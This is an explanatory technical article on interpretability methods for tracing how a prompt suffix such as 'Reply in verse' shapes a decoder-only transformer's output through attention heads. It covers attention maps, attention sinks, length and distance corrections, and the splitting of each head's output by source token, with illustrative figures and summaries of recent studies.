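# Tracing a suffix's influence through attention heads, and comparing attention maps before and after control

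## How a suffix can influence an answer in a decoder-only transformer

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt. People often end the prompt with a short instruction, such as "Reply in verse", "Keep it formal" or "Answer in French", which can change the tone, style or content of everything the model writes afterwards. This influence has to travel through attention heads, small units inside the model that copy information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. An attention map is a table showing which positions each head takes information from. Researchers use these maps, together with experiments on the heads, to find out which heads carry an instruction and what changes inside the model when someone alters it.

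An attribute is a property of the answer that one wants to control, such as sentiment, style or formality. The suffix is the text at the end of the input that states the attribute or asks about it. Control is any intervention meant to change the attribute, whether by rewording the suffix, training a special prefix, adding a vector to the model's internal values (a steering vector) or editing attention directly. The running example is the question "What is time?", followed by either "Reply in verse." or "Reply in prose." The example and all numbers attached to it are invented for illustration.

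### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The division can be quirky. A name such as "Ralph" is often a single token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as

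P(t_1, …, t_n) = P(t_1) × P(t_2 | t_1) × … × P(t_n | t_1, …, t_n−1)

The software produces an answer one token at a time. It picks a token using the model's probabilities for the next token given the text so far, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A suffix influences the answer by changing these probabilities.

Every token position carries a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as a learned code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward block. Heads and blocks add their results to the vector rather than overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, where what one layer adds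 stays unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Feed-forward blocks process each position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions within a run of the model, so a search for the influence of "verse" on the first word of the answer has to examine them.

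### One attention head, written out

Take a head that is working at position t. It multiplies the vector at t by a matrix W_Q to get a query, q_t. It multiplies the vector at each position j by two other matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key k_j and a value v_j. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

A[t,j] = softmax over j of (q_t · k_j / √d), for j ≤ t

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, often 64 or 128. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights in a row are positive and add up to 1. The head then adds to the residual stream at position t

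output at t = Σ_j A[t,j] v_j W_O

where W_O is a matrix that turns the mixed values back into a vector of the residual stream's size. The table A is the head's attention map, with one row for each reading position and one column for each position read.

The condition j ≤ t is the causal mask, which makes this kind of transformer "decoder-only" in the sense used here. The model applies the mask by adding −∞ to the score of every later position, which the softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the model trains by predicting the next token, and without a mask a position could attend to the token it has to predict.

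Suppose, for illustration, that at the last position before the answer, a head's scaled scores are 4 for the first token of the prompt, 2 for "verse", 1 for "time", and low enough elsewhere to ignore. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the weights are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The large weight on the first token is typical of an attention sink, a position that receives much attention whatever its content.

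Elhage and colleagues split the head into two parts. The query-key part (QK, made up of W_Q and W_K) determines where the head reads, and the output-value part (OV, made up of W_V and W_O) determines what it copies from there. The two can vary separately. For example, if a head puts 0.11 on "verse" in one run and 0.11 on "prose" in the other, with the rest of the row unchanged, the two maps are identical even though the head has copied a different word's content into the answer position. An attention map displays only the QK part. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) observes that one can plot a map and read it directly. A value vector, by contrast, is a dense list of numbers, none of which need correspond to anything a person could name. This convenience probably explains much of why attention maps are popular, but it is a poor reason to examine only the maps.

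### The key-value cache

During generation, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier positions at each layer in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to recompute the whole text for each new token. For each new token, the model computes a query, key and value, uses the query to read from the cache, and adds the new key and value without changing the existing entries. So when the model writes the tenth word of a poem, it uses the same stored keys and values for "verse" as it did for the first word, but with a new query.

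Loading this cache at every step is slow, so many models make it smaller. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The number of groups can range from one, which is multi-query attention, to one per head, which is ordinary multi-head attention. In the paper's largest T5 model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average benchmark score fell only from 47.2 to 47.1.

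Even with this sharing, every query head has its own attention map and its own slice of W_O, so the heads in a group can read from different positions and write different outputs. But because they use the same keys and values, an analyst who edits the stored value for "verse" changes the input of the whole group and cannot credit the result to one head.

Because of the mask and the cache, a token's stored representation cannot reflect anything that comes later. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about a passage. Across 21 decoder-only models, accuracy averaged 69.26% when the passage came first and 54.54% when it came after the question and options. Models with bidirectional attention showed almost no gap. The final position could attend to everything in both orders, but when the passage came last, the model had encoded the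 options without it. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, because the second copies could attend to the passage.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) found in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* that the same remedy works in commercial models. Giving the entire prompt twice significantly improved results in 47 of 70 model-benchmark combinations and worsened none, while padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

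### Three places for a control

In the running example, the suffix comes between the question and the answer. The tokens of "What is time?" come before the suffix, so their stored keys and values are identical in the verse and prose runs. The runs differ only from the word "verse" or "prose" onward.

A judging suffix instead comes after the answer. The input contains the question, then a finished reply, then "Was the reply in verse? Yes or No". The suffix cannot influence that reply in the same pass, because every answer position gives it a weight of exactly zero in every head and every layer, and the answer's tokens were already fixed. The suffix does affect the token that follows it, the "Yes" or "No".

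The judgement can influence an answer only indirectly, in one of two ways. It can be included in a new prompt, where it comes before a new answer. Alternatively, gradients can be used to measure how a small change in each earlier internal value would raise or lower the probability of "Yes". This calculation runs backwards along the attention links, from later positions to earlier ones. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, use such gradients to adjust the prompt's keys and values and then sample a new answer. Both methods generate a new answer rather than changing the old one. An attention map that shows a judging suffix attending to the old answer is evidence about how the model judged that answer, but gives little evidence about how the model wrote it.

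Learned controls replace the written instruction with trained vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) put these vectors after the prompt, where a written suffix would go. For example, "Why can't penguins fly?" might be followed by one trained token for Spanish, one that means "and", and one for a length of 10 to 50 words. They train each behaviour's token so that the model's output distribution matches the one it produces when given the same instruction in words. For single behaviours, the tokens worked about as well as the written instructions.

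*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trains keys and values at every layer for a few imaginary tokens placed before the prompt. Li and Liang also tried placing the trained vectors between the input and the answer, which worked slightly worse. On a task of describing restaurants, the prefix had a BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts, of 69.7, while the version in the middle scored between 66.7 and 67.9. Their explanation is that a prefix can alter how the model encodes both the input and the answer, while a control in the middle can affect only the answer, but they did not test this separately. The small gap still suggests that a suffix can have most of a prefix's effect without changing how the model encodes the question.

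Position also affects what the control's own vectors contain. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves, layer by layer, that under a causal mask the internal states of a learned prompt at the start depend only on that prompt, so they are the same for every question. A learned token at the end can attend to the question, so its keys and values may mix "Spanish" with "penguins". The same is true of the word "verse" after "What is time?".

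### The direct route and the relay route

Suppose the model is about to write the first word of a poem about time. On the direct route, a head at that position attends to "verse" and copies some of its content into the residual stream, which raises the scores of words that could open a poem. This connection appears as a single link in one attention map.

On the relay route, the suffix's content reaches the answer position through another token. Chat models usually place a marker between the user's message and the reply. In an early layer, a head at the marker attends to "verse" and copies its content to the marker's position. In a later layer, a head at the answer position attends to the marker and copies that content. The answer position can therefore receive the instruction while giving almost no attention weight to "verse" itself.

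Elhage and colleagues show that two heads in sequence behave like one "virtual" head whose attention map is the product of the two maps. Suppose the answer position attends to "verse" with weight 0.01 and to the marker with weight 0.6, and the marker attended to "verse" with weight 0.5 in the earlier layer. The relay through the marker then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, thirty times the direct one. These figures are illustrative, and the product is only a rough guide in a real model because it leaves out the feed-forward blocks between the two heads and doesn't show whether the later head copies the part of the marker's vector that came from "verse".

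When the suffix is at the end of the prompt, the causal mask limits which tokens can relay its influence to the rest of the answer. The suffix's own later tokens (the full stop after "verse", for instance), any markers before the reply, and the words of the answer itself can all do so, but the question's tokens come too early. Once the model has written two rhyming lines, those lines are strong evidence that a third should follow, and the model could continue in verse without attending to the instruction again.

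Blocking experiments are one way to look for relays. Ok and Lee kept the passage first but stopped the options from attending to it, while the final position could still attend to the passage directly. Accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%, which suggests that much of the passage's influence passed through the options. Some of the fall is probably damage from the intervention, because the models scored 54.54% in the unfavourable order, where the options also could not attend to the passage.

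### Why a low weight on the suffix proves little

The relay route is one reason an answer can depend heavily on a suffix even when the answer tokens attend to it only weakly. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) made the general point that layers mix information from different tokens, so attention to a position in a late layer is not the same as attention to the word originally there.

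Even on the direct route, a token's contribution depends on the length of the vector the head copies from it as well as on the attention weight. The head described earlier gave 0.84 to the first token and 0.11 to "verse". If the vector from the first token has length 0.1 and the one from "verse" has length 5, the contributions have lengths of about 0.08 and 0.55. "Verse" then gets about an eighth as much attention as the first token but contributes more than six times as much. This pattern is plausible, since Elhage and colleagues note that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a resting place, and that the value vectors there are small.

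Averaging attention across heads can also hide a strong link. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If one head gives 0.9 of its attention to "verse" and the rest give it none, the average is below 0.001.

The suffix can also change where a head attends even if the head doesn't attend to the suffix itself. Once information about verse has reached the answer position, it enters the queries that later heads compute there. One such head might then attend to the last line break, whereas in the prose run it would have attended elsewhere. Its attention map would show little weight on the suffix in either case.

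### Four questions to keep apart

Most mistakes in reading attention maps come from answering one of these questions with evidence about another.

- Where does the head look? The attention map answers this for one head, one input and one reading position.
- What does it copy? That depends on the values and on W_O, which the map leaves out. A head may look hard at "verse" and copy little more than the fact that a sentence ended there.
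- Does the answer depend on it? A head can read the right word, copy the right content and still be dispensable, because another head does the same job. Only an experiment that removes or replaces the head's contribution can settle this.
- Does control change any of these? Different controls touch different parts. Changing "verse" to "prose" may leave a map as it was and alter only what the head copies. The method of Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, acts on the map itself, by adding a constant to the scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax. In the illustrative head, adding 2 to the score of "verse" would lift its weight from 0.11 to 0.49.

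The last two questions are particularly easy to confuse. Earlier work held that a learned prefix cannot really alter a head's attention pattern and can only add a bias to its output. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes this with experiments in which prefixes considerably changed the attention patterns of large models, and longer prefixes changed them more. However, the same prefixes performed badly on the tasks they were meant to improve.

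## Preparing matched prompts and measuring attention to the suffix

To trace a suffix's influence through a model, the analyst first needs prompts that differ only in the attribute, and a score for how much the answer changes with it. Later experiments on attention heads can explain only the differences that the prompts create and the score measures.

### Prompts that differ in one word

The prompts "What is time? Reply in verse." and "What is time? Reply in prose." differ by one word. If both words have the same number of tokens, the two prompts line up token by token, and the analyst can compare their attention maps cell by cell. If the tokenizer splits only one of the words in two, every later token shifts by one position. Choosing another word is usually easier than fixing the alignment.

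*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds pairs like this from NormBank, a collection of judgements about social norms. In one pair, somebody cooks food on a boat, which is labelled expected if their role is "chef" and taboo if it is "engineer". Even careful pairing needs checking, since 4 of the 1,536 pairs in one of the paper's test sets had identical text but conflicting labels.

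The heads that a pair of prompts can reveal depend on what the analyst swaps. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses short lists that pair entities with attributes, such as "Anna, pear, Ben, fig, Anna", where the model should continue with "pear". Putting Ben's pair first moves the right answer to another slot without changing it, so this swap picks out heads that track slots. Exchanging the two fruits changes the right answer but keeps it in the same slot, so this swap picks out heads that fetch the word. In the running example, replacing "verse" with "prose" picks out heads that respond to the attribute. A head that only detects that an instruction is present behaves the same way in both runs, so the comparison does not pick it out.

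A third prompt with a neutral suffix makes such heads detectable again. The suffix "Reply in words." has the same length and grammar as the other two but gives no specific instruction. A head that always attends to whatever comes just before the answer will attend to the neutral suffix as strongly as to "Reply in verse."

Without this control, the effect of a longer prompt can be mistaken for the effect of what was added to it, as an experiment by Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* suggests. They took tasks that a model had solved and added constraints that its own correct answer already met. Models then failed some of those tasks. To check whether longer prompts were to blame, the researchers also paraphrased the tasks to the same word count without adding constraints. On mathematics, six models kept 92.6 to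 97.9% of their successes with the long paraphrase and 86.5 to 91.3% with the constraints. Qi and colleagues call the loss from length negligible, but in four of the six models it is more than half as large as the loss with constraints.

One question is too few, since a head may respond to "time" rather than to verse. The analyst should write dozens or hundreds of questions, attach all three suffixes to each, and keep those where the model writes verse when told to. A strict filter can discard too many prompts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) keeps every pair that the model answers correctly, because with few examples in the prompt, two of its model families rarely gave even a correct answer a probability of 0.9.

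### Marking the spans

The next step is to label every token position as part of one of five spans:

- the first token, usually a special marker for the start of the text
- the question
- the suffix, with separate labels for the attribute word ("verse") and the closing full stop
- the chat-template tokens, which the software inserts around the user's message
- the answer

Template tokens should have their own label because the last of them is often the position from which the model predicts the first word of the answer. They also differ between models. Among the model families compared in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), the last template token is a double line break after a header in Llama 3, a single line break in Gemma 3, and a double line break after an empty reasoning block in Qwen 3.5.

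The labels should come from the tokenized full text, because tokenizing the question, suffix and answer separately can give different tokens where they join. Gao and colleagues check that appending a candidate answer doesn't change the prompt's tokens. This check takes a line of code and catches most such errors.

### Choosing a score for the attribute

The cheapest score compares two possible next tokens. Suppose a poem about time is likely to begin with "O" and a prose answer with "Time". The score is then

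logit("O") − logit("Time")

Subtracting logits gives the same number as subtracting log-probabilities, because the softmax divides both exponentials by the same total. The score takes one run of the model and has no sampling noise. It works well when a single word, such as "Yes" or "No", identifies the attribute, but a single word rarely identifies style. For example, a poem can also open with "Time", and this score would count it as prose.

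A broader score uses two answers written in advance, one in verse and one in prose. The analyst feeds each to the model after the prompt, a procedure known as teacher forcing, and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens gives

score = (1/n_v) log P(verse answer | prompt) − (1/n_p) log P(prose answer | prompt)

where n_v and n_p are the lengths of the two answers. The division matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a 12-token verse answer has a total log-probability of −24 and a 20-token prose answer has −30. The verse answer is more probable as a whole, but per token it scores −2.0 against −1.5. The analyst should pick one convention beforehand and look at how the score changes when the suffix changes, which removes much of the model's standing preference for one of the texts. Generative Causal Mediation, a method for locating heads by patching, also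 scores whole answers. The weakness of this approach is that it covers only two texts. A model may become more inclined to write verse in general while finding this particular poem no more likely.

The third option is to let the model write freely and have another model judge the result. A judge can recognise a poem that nobody anticipated. But it gives one number for a whole answer, so it cannot show where in the text the change began. It also misses any shift in probability too small to alter the words. Judges are also less reliable for some categories than others. Nguyen and Salim used one to sort models' written reasoning by strategy and compared its labels with their own. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It was 0.88 for fact-checking but 0.60 for reasoning from the logic of the sentence.

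Because there are a thousand or more heads to test, the whole-answer score is probably the best default for style. A judge can then check the few heads that matter most.

### When the score changes the conclusion

Gao and colleagues showed in August 2026 that this choice can matter a lot. They gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about situations from NormBank, with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They computed steering vectors from matched pairs of prompts by averaging the difference in the model's internal state just before the answer between two versions, such as expected and taboo. Adding the expected-minus-taboo vector should push the model towards judging behaviour as expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and changed which letter stood for which judgement.

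With the original letters, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the opposite one by 4.63, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. When A stood for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the same vectors moved the model by 3.00 towards the original target letters, but by −0.33 towards the target meanings. Across all five reassignments, the shift by letter ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the shift by meaning from −0.97 to 2.18. Much of the original 4.63 was therefore a preference for particular letters, which a researcher who used only the original letters would have reported as a change in social judgement.

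On Social Chemistry 101, another collection of social judgements, the vectors instead followed meaning more than letters under all five reassignments. The vectors from Qwen2.5, one of the four models, also did so in a NormBank test that varied the row order and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers.

Gao and colleagues applied published steering vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 chat models, and had three judge models rate the free-text answers from 0 to 10. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice scores but none that they could detect in free text (−0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points. Only the directions of these effects can be compared, because the two tests use different scales and steering strengths.

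An analyst who ranks heads by their effect on the letter "C" could end up with heads that handle letters. The letter effect was only 0.004 on a probability scale for vectors taken at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, compared with 0.218 for vectors taken just before the answer. Swapping the letters in half of the prompts is an easy precaution, but for an attribute such as verse, avoiding letters altogether makes more sense.

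### Suffix attention mass

With the spans marked, attention to the suffix is a sum. Let S be the set of suffix positions. For layer l, head h and reading position t, the suffix attention mass is

m_lh(t) = Σ_j∈S A_lh[t,j]

which is the share of the head's attention at t that falls on the suffix. Guardieiro and colleagues use the same quantity, under the name instruction attention mass, for an instruction at the start of the prompt.

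It is easy to pick the wrong rows. The model predicts answer token i from position i − 1, so the row that matters for the first word of the answer belongs to the last token of the prompt. *HIPO* (2026), a method for training models to rank system instructions above user requests, takes its measurements at exactly this position and calls it the response onset. For a prompt of p tokens and an answer of n tokens, the average over the answer is

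M_lh = (1/n) × [m_lh(p) + m_lh(p+1) + … + m_lh(p+n−1)]

With a 20-token prompt and a 30-token answer, the average covers rows 20 to 49. Using the answer tokens' own rows, 21 to 50, would leave out row 20, where the model predicts the first word of the answer. That row is often the most informative one for style. It would also add row 50, where the model predicts whatever comes after the answer.

If the model writes different answers in the verse and prose runs, the two averages cover different words, so a fair comparison requires feeding the same answer to the model in both runs. Attention to the instruction can also fade over a long answer. A single average doesn't show this, so a plot of m_lh(t) against t should accompany it.

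Averaging over layers discards even more information. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) measures attention to a prompt made of trained vectors. The prompt's share of attention, averaged over heads, peaks at 0.252 in layer 7 and falls to 0.021 in the final layer. Blocking access to the prompt returned accuracy to the level without any such prompt, so the small share in the final layer doesn't show that the prompt had little effect.

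The same paper shows which parts of a long instruction receive attention by plotting the running total along the instruction's tokens. For a written instruction of about 1,850 tokens, most of the increase came at the opening statement of the task and the closing rule about format, with little in between. For a five-token suffix, a bar chart with one bar per token is enough. This breakdown is useful because attention to "verse" and attention to the full stop call for different follow-up experiments.

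### Getting the maps out of the software

Most software no longer produces attention maps by default. The *Attention backends* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used library explains that basic attention slows the model down by building the full matrix in memory. Faster versions such as FlashAttention compute the same output in small blocks and never store the whole matrix, so they have no map to return.

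The usual remedy is to select the basic version, which the library calls "eager", but its maps take up a lot of memory. For a text of 2,000 tokens and a model with 1,024 heads, they contain about 4.1 billion weights, or roughly 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A practical routine is to generate the answer with a fast version, save the text, and then run the model once over the whole text in eager mode. In each layer, the analyst can add up the weights on each span for the answer rows and discard the rest. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses a similar method, recording the weights in a second run over the same text where the software returned none.

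*Counting on Thinking* records only five full-attention layers per model, so its averages describe only those layers. Some models also contain sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Once the answer is longer than the window, these layers give the suffix a weight of exactly zero. Because the architecture causes this zero, it should not count as evidence that the model has stopped using the instruction.

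### Why the first token distorts the ranking

An example input of 20 tokens consists of the first token, a 14-token question somewhat longer than "What is time?", and a 5-token suffix. To keep the arithmetic simple, the input has no template tokens, and the reading position is the last one in the prompt.

| | First token | Question | Suffix | Suffix share without the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
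| Head A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Head B places 0.40 of its attention on the suffix, twice head A's 0.20. If the analyst leaves out the first token and rescales the rest to sum to 1, head A has the larger share, at 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 compared with 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42 for head B.

The argument for leaving out the first token is that it is usually an attention sink. The weights in a row must add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful, and every later position can attend to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) finds that the first token's key vector, like its value vector, is unusually short, but the key still gets high attention scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

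Attending to the sink nearly switches a head off. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes an example in Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise the head attends to the first token, whose value vector has the smallest norm, so it adds almost nothing.

Barbero and colleagues report that the attention sink at the first token receives almost 80% of attention in Llama 3.1 405B in a typical prompt. The share of heads that give this token more than 0.8 of their attention on average is 46% in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Raw suffix mass is therefore hard to compare between models of different sizes, because a larger model may show less of it only because more of its heads are idle at any given moment.

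*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tests whether heads read information from the attention sink. Spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off, at the layers tested. This fits the idea that heads use the sink to avoid adding anything.

Even so, the rescaled share should be reported alongside the raw mass, not instead of it. The raw mass measures how much of the suffix enters the head's output, before allowing for the length of the value vectors, and it is still higher for head B. The rescaled share measures how much of the head's attention outside the sink goes to the suffix, so it becomes unstable when little attention falls there. For example, a head with 0.99 on the first token and 0.008 on the suffix gets a share of 0.80 while doing almost nothing. Excluding heads with less than a minimum amount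 of attention outside the sink, such as 0.05, removes these cases.

The attention sink should be corrected for in the analysis, after the run, rather than by deleting the first token from the prompt. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with a start marker always in first position. Removing the marker at test time eliminated the sink but effectively broke the model, raising the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

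*Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that sinks also often form on full stops and line breaks, and grow stronger in the middle and later layers. The suffix "Reply in verse." ends in a full stop, so some of the attention it receives may be sink attention. The full stop may equally be a relay that has absorbed the content of "verse". Attention weights alone cannot distinguish the two, though a very short value vector would point to a sink.

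Automatic sink detection can fail on short prompts. One rule in the survey marks a token as a sink if its total attention exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. In a 20-token prompt, no token can receive more than 20 times the average, so the rule would never find a sink at that threshold.

Among newer designs, Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, which weakens sinks by putting a gate on each head's output, and GPT-OSS, which gives heads a learned bias to absorb spare attention. In a model with such a bias, the attention weights on actual tokens can add up to less than 1, and the first token may need no correction.

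### Correcting for length and distance

A longer suffix receives more attention even if the head spreads its weights at random. In the 20-token example, even attention would give the suffix 5/20 = 0.25, or 5/19 = 0.26 without the first token. Dividing the rescaled shares by 0.26 gives about 2.5 for head A and 1.6 for head B, so both heads give the suffix more than an even share. The even share shrinks as the answer grows, falling to 5/49, or about 0.10, by row 49, so each row's share has to be divided by that row's even share before averaging.

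*From Noise to Diversity* (2026), which studies random vectors inserted between a question and its answer, instead compares attention to the inserted vectors with attention to the question. It divides the attention mass on each span by the number of tokens in the span. In the example, head A averages 0.040 per suffix token and 0.007 per question token, a ratio of 5.6. Head B averages 0.080 and 0.039, a ratio of 2.0. An advantage of this comparison is that a change in sink attention affects both spans alike.

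Some corrections for length reintroduce the sink problem. To score attention to constraints, Qi and colleagues find the smallest set of tokens that holds at least half of a head's attention, take the fraction of those tokens that belong to the constraint, and divide it by the constraint's share of the whole text. Head A would score zero because its first token alone holds more than half of its attention. Head B would score 2.5, assuming even attention within each span. In a model where half of the heads give over 0.8 of their attention to the first token, all of those heads would score zero.

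Using this score, Qi and colleagues found that seven models attended more to the constraints when they failed a mathematics task than when they solved it, especially late in the answer. Part of the late rise may come from how the score is calculated. The constraint's share of the text falls as the answer grows, so the score rises even if the fraction in the top set stays the same. The gap between failures and successes is harder to explain this way, and it is a reason not to treat attention to an instruction as a measure of how well the model handles it.

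Distance is a separate problem because a suffix sits right next to the answer, and many heads attend more to nearby tokens regardless of their content. A head that always attends to the previous token would give "Reply in verse." a high mass at the start of the answer and a low one a few words later. Several measures can identify such heads. *HIPO* compares the mass on the nearest fifth of the prompt with the mass on the farthest fifth. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, computes the share of attention on the more recent half of the text. This share is about 0.5 for even attention and close to 1 for a head that attends to the latest tokens.

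Sinks also distort mean distance, since the first token is the most distant. One head in that paper has 0.94 of its attention on the first token and a mean distance of 0.94, so it appears to use long-range context when it is mostly idle. The paper describes a head with eight such statistics but notes that they amount to only about two independent ones, so a long list of attention statistics can contain much less evidence than it seems to.

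The neutral suffix controls for both length and distance because it has the same number of tokens in the same positions. Suppose head A gives 0.20 of its attention to "Reply in verse." and 0.05 to "Reply in words.", while head B gives 0.40 and 0.38. Head B attends to that part of the prompt almost equally with either suffix, so head A is the better candidate. Head B is still a candidate, though, because a head can copy different content with the same attention weights.

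Few heads will have patterns as clear as these two. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorted the non-sink attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B into twelve categories, such as attention to the previous token or to tokens 9 to 16 places back. For the median head, the largest category held less than a quarter of that attention. When heads are ranked by suffix mass, the values will usually decline gradually, with no clear cut-off.

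It is also wise to choose the heads on one set of questions and measure them on another, because heads at the top of a long ranking are there partly by chance. *Counting on Thinking* uses a training portion of the data to choose the heads that together hold 90% of the relevant attention, then keeps the list fixed. This gave 15 heads per Qwen model and 17 per Gemma model.

### Attention to a claim in ten models

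Nguyen and Salim's August 2026 study of beliefs and facts applies several of these steps. Its prompts have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, but models often answer no when X is false. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,000 statements, half of them false, using 18 expressions in place of "believe". On average, accuracy with "I vaguely remember" was 50 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones, while accuracy with "I seriously doubt" was 14 points lower for true claims.

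The models seem to answer whether X is true instead of the question asked. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for expressions such as "believe" and "think". If fact-checking causes the errors, a model might attend more to the claim when it answers incorrectly.

To test this, they ran each model in eager mode on the prompts with false claims and recorded the attention of the last prompt token. They added up the weights on both occurrences of X in each head, then averaged over all heads and layers to get the share of attention on X for each question. This share was higher for questions the model answered wrongly in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. It was 0.038 for correct answers and 0.071 for wrong ones in the Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, and 0.016 and 0.022 in Llama 3.1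 8B. In Llama 3.2 3B it was 0.015 for both groups.

Longer claims collect more attention and might also be harder, so Nguyen and Salim fitted a regression for each model:

attention share = b_0 + b_1 × (1 if wrong, 0 if right) + b_2 × (number of tokens in the claim)

Here b_1 is the difference between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length. It was positive in all ten models and significant in the same nine. For the large Qwen model it was 0.029, compared with a raw difference of 0.033, so length explained little of the gap.

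The result is still a correlation, because attention was not assigned at random. A claim that the model easily detects as false might both attract attention and prompt a correction. The averages also include sinks. If heads put less attention on the sinks for some questions, their attention to all other tokens, including the claim, would rise. A comparison with the other prompt tokens would have helped to rule this out. The models could also write out their reasoning before answering, so the first word of the reply, which is predicted at the last prompt token, may not be the answer. The strongest models made few mistakes, and the figure for Llama 3.3 70B is based on 23 wrong answers.

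Nguyen and Salim then lowered the attention scores from the answer tokens to the claim in every head while the model wrote its reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 82.4%, averaged over true and false claims. On a control task that asked whether the same claims were true, accuracy fell only from 80.7% to 79.6%, so the model had not simply become more likely to say yes. In eight of the other nine models, accuracy changed by about one point or less, and in Llama 3.2 3B it fell by 2.4 points. Attention to the claim predicted errors in nine models, but reducing it clearly helped in only one. The claim may still have caused errors in the eight models where accuracy barely changed. The intervention did not alter attention among the prompt tokens, so the claim could still influence the answer through other parts of the prompt.

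## From attention weights to what each head adds to the answer

Suffix attention mass leaves out the values and W_O, which also affect what a head adds to the answer. A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so an analyst can split it by source token with simple arithmetic.

### Splitting a head's output by source token

Restricting the sum to the suffix positions S gives the suffix's part of the head's output at position t:

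c_S(t) = Σ_j∈S A[t,j] v_j W_O

The parts for the first token, the question and the template tokens have the same form. All the parts add up to the head's full output.

This split is exact, but it goes back only one step. By a middle layer, the value stored at "verse" also reflects the words before it, and layer normalisation makes it hard to divide that value among them. Before each attention block, and again before the final logits, the model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of the vector's own size. Since the divisor depends on the whole vector, each word's contribution can't be computed separately and then added to the others. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, treat the divisor as a constant, fixed at its value in the actual run, so that every step from the residual stream to the head's output is linear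 given the attention weights.

The vector c_S(t) has hundreds or thousands of entries, so ranking heads requires reducing it to one number. The ranking can depend on how this is done.

### The length of the suffix's part

The simplest choice is the vector's length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used it to study BERT, a model in which tokens attend in both directions. Earlier researchers had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to separator tokens, which carry no content. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the separators received large weights, but the vectors copied from them were short, so they contributed little. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but nearly the same attention weights.

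If decoder-only models behave the same way, vector length will be greater for "verse" than for "in" and the full stop, even where the attention weights are not. Measuring length also doesn't require choosing output words, so it is a good first filter. The analyst should add up the suffix tokens' vectors before measuring the length, because vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel.

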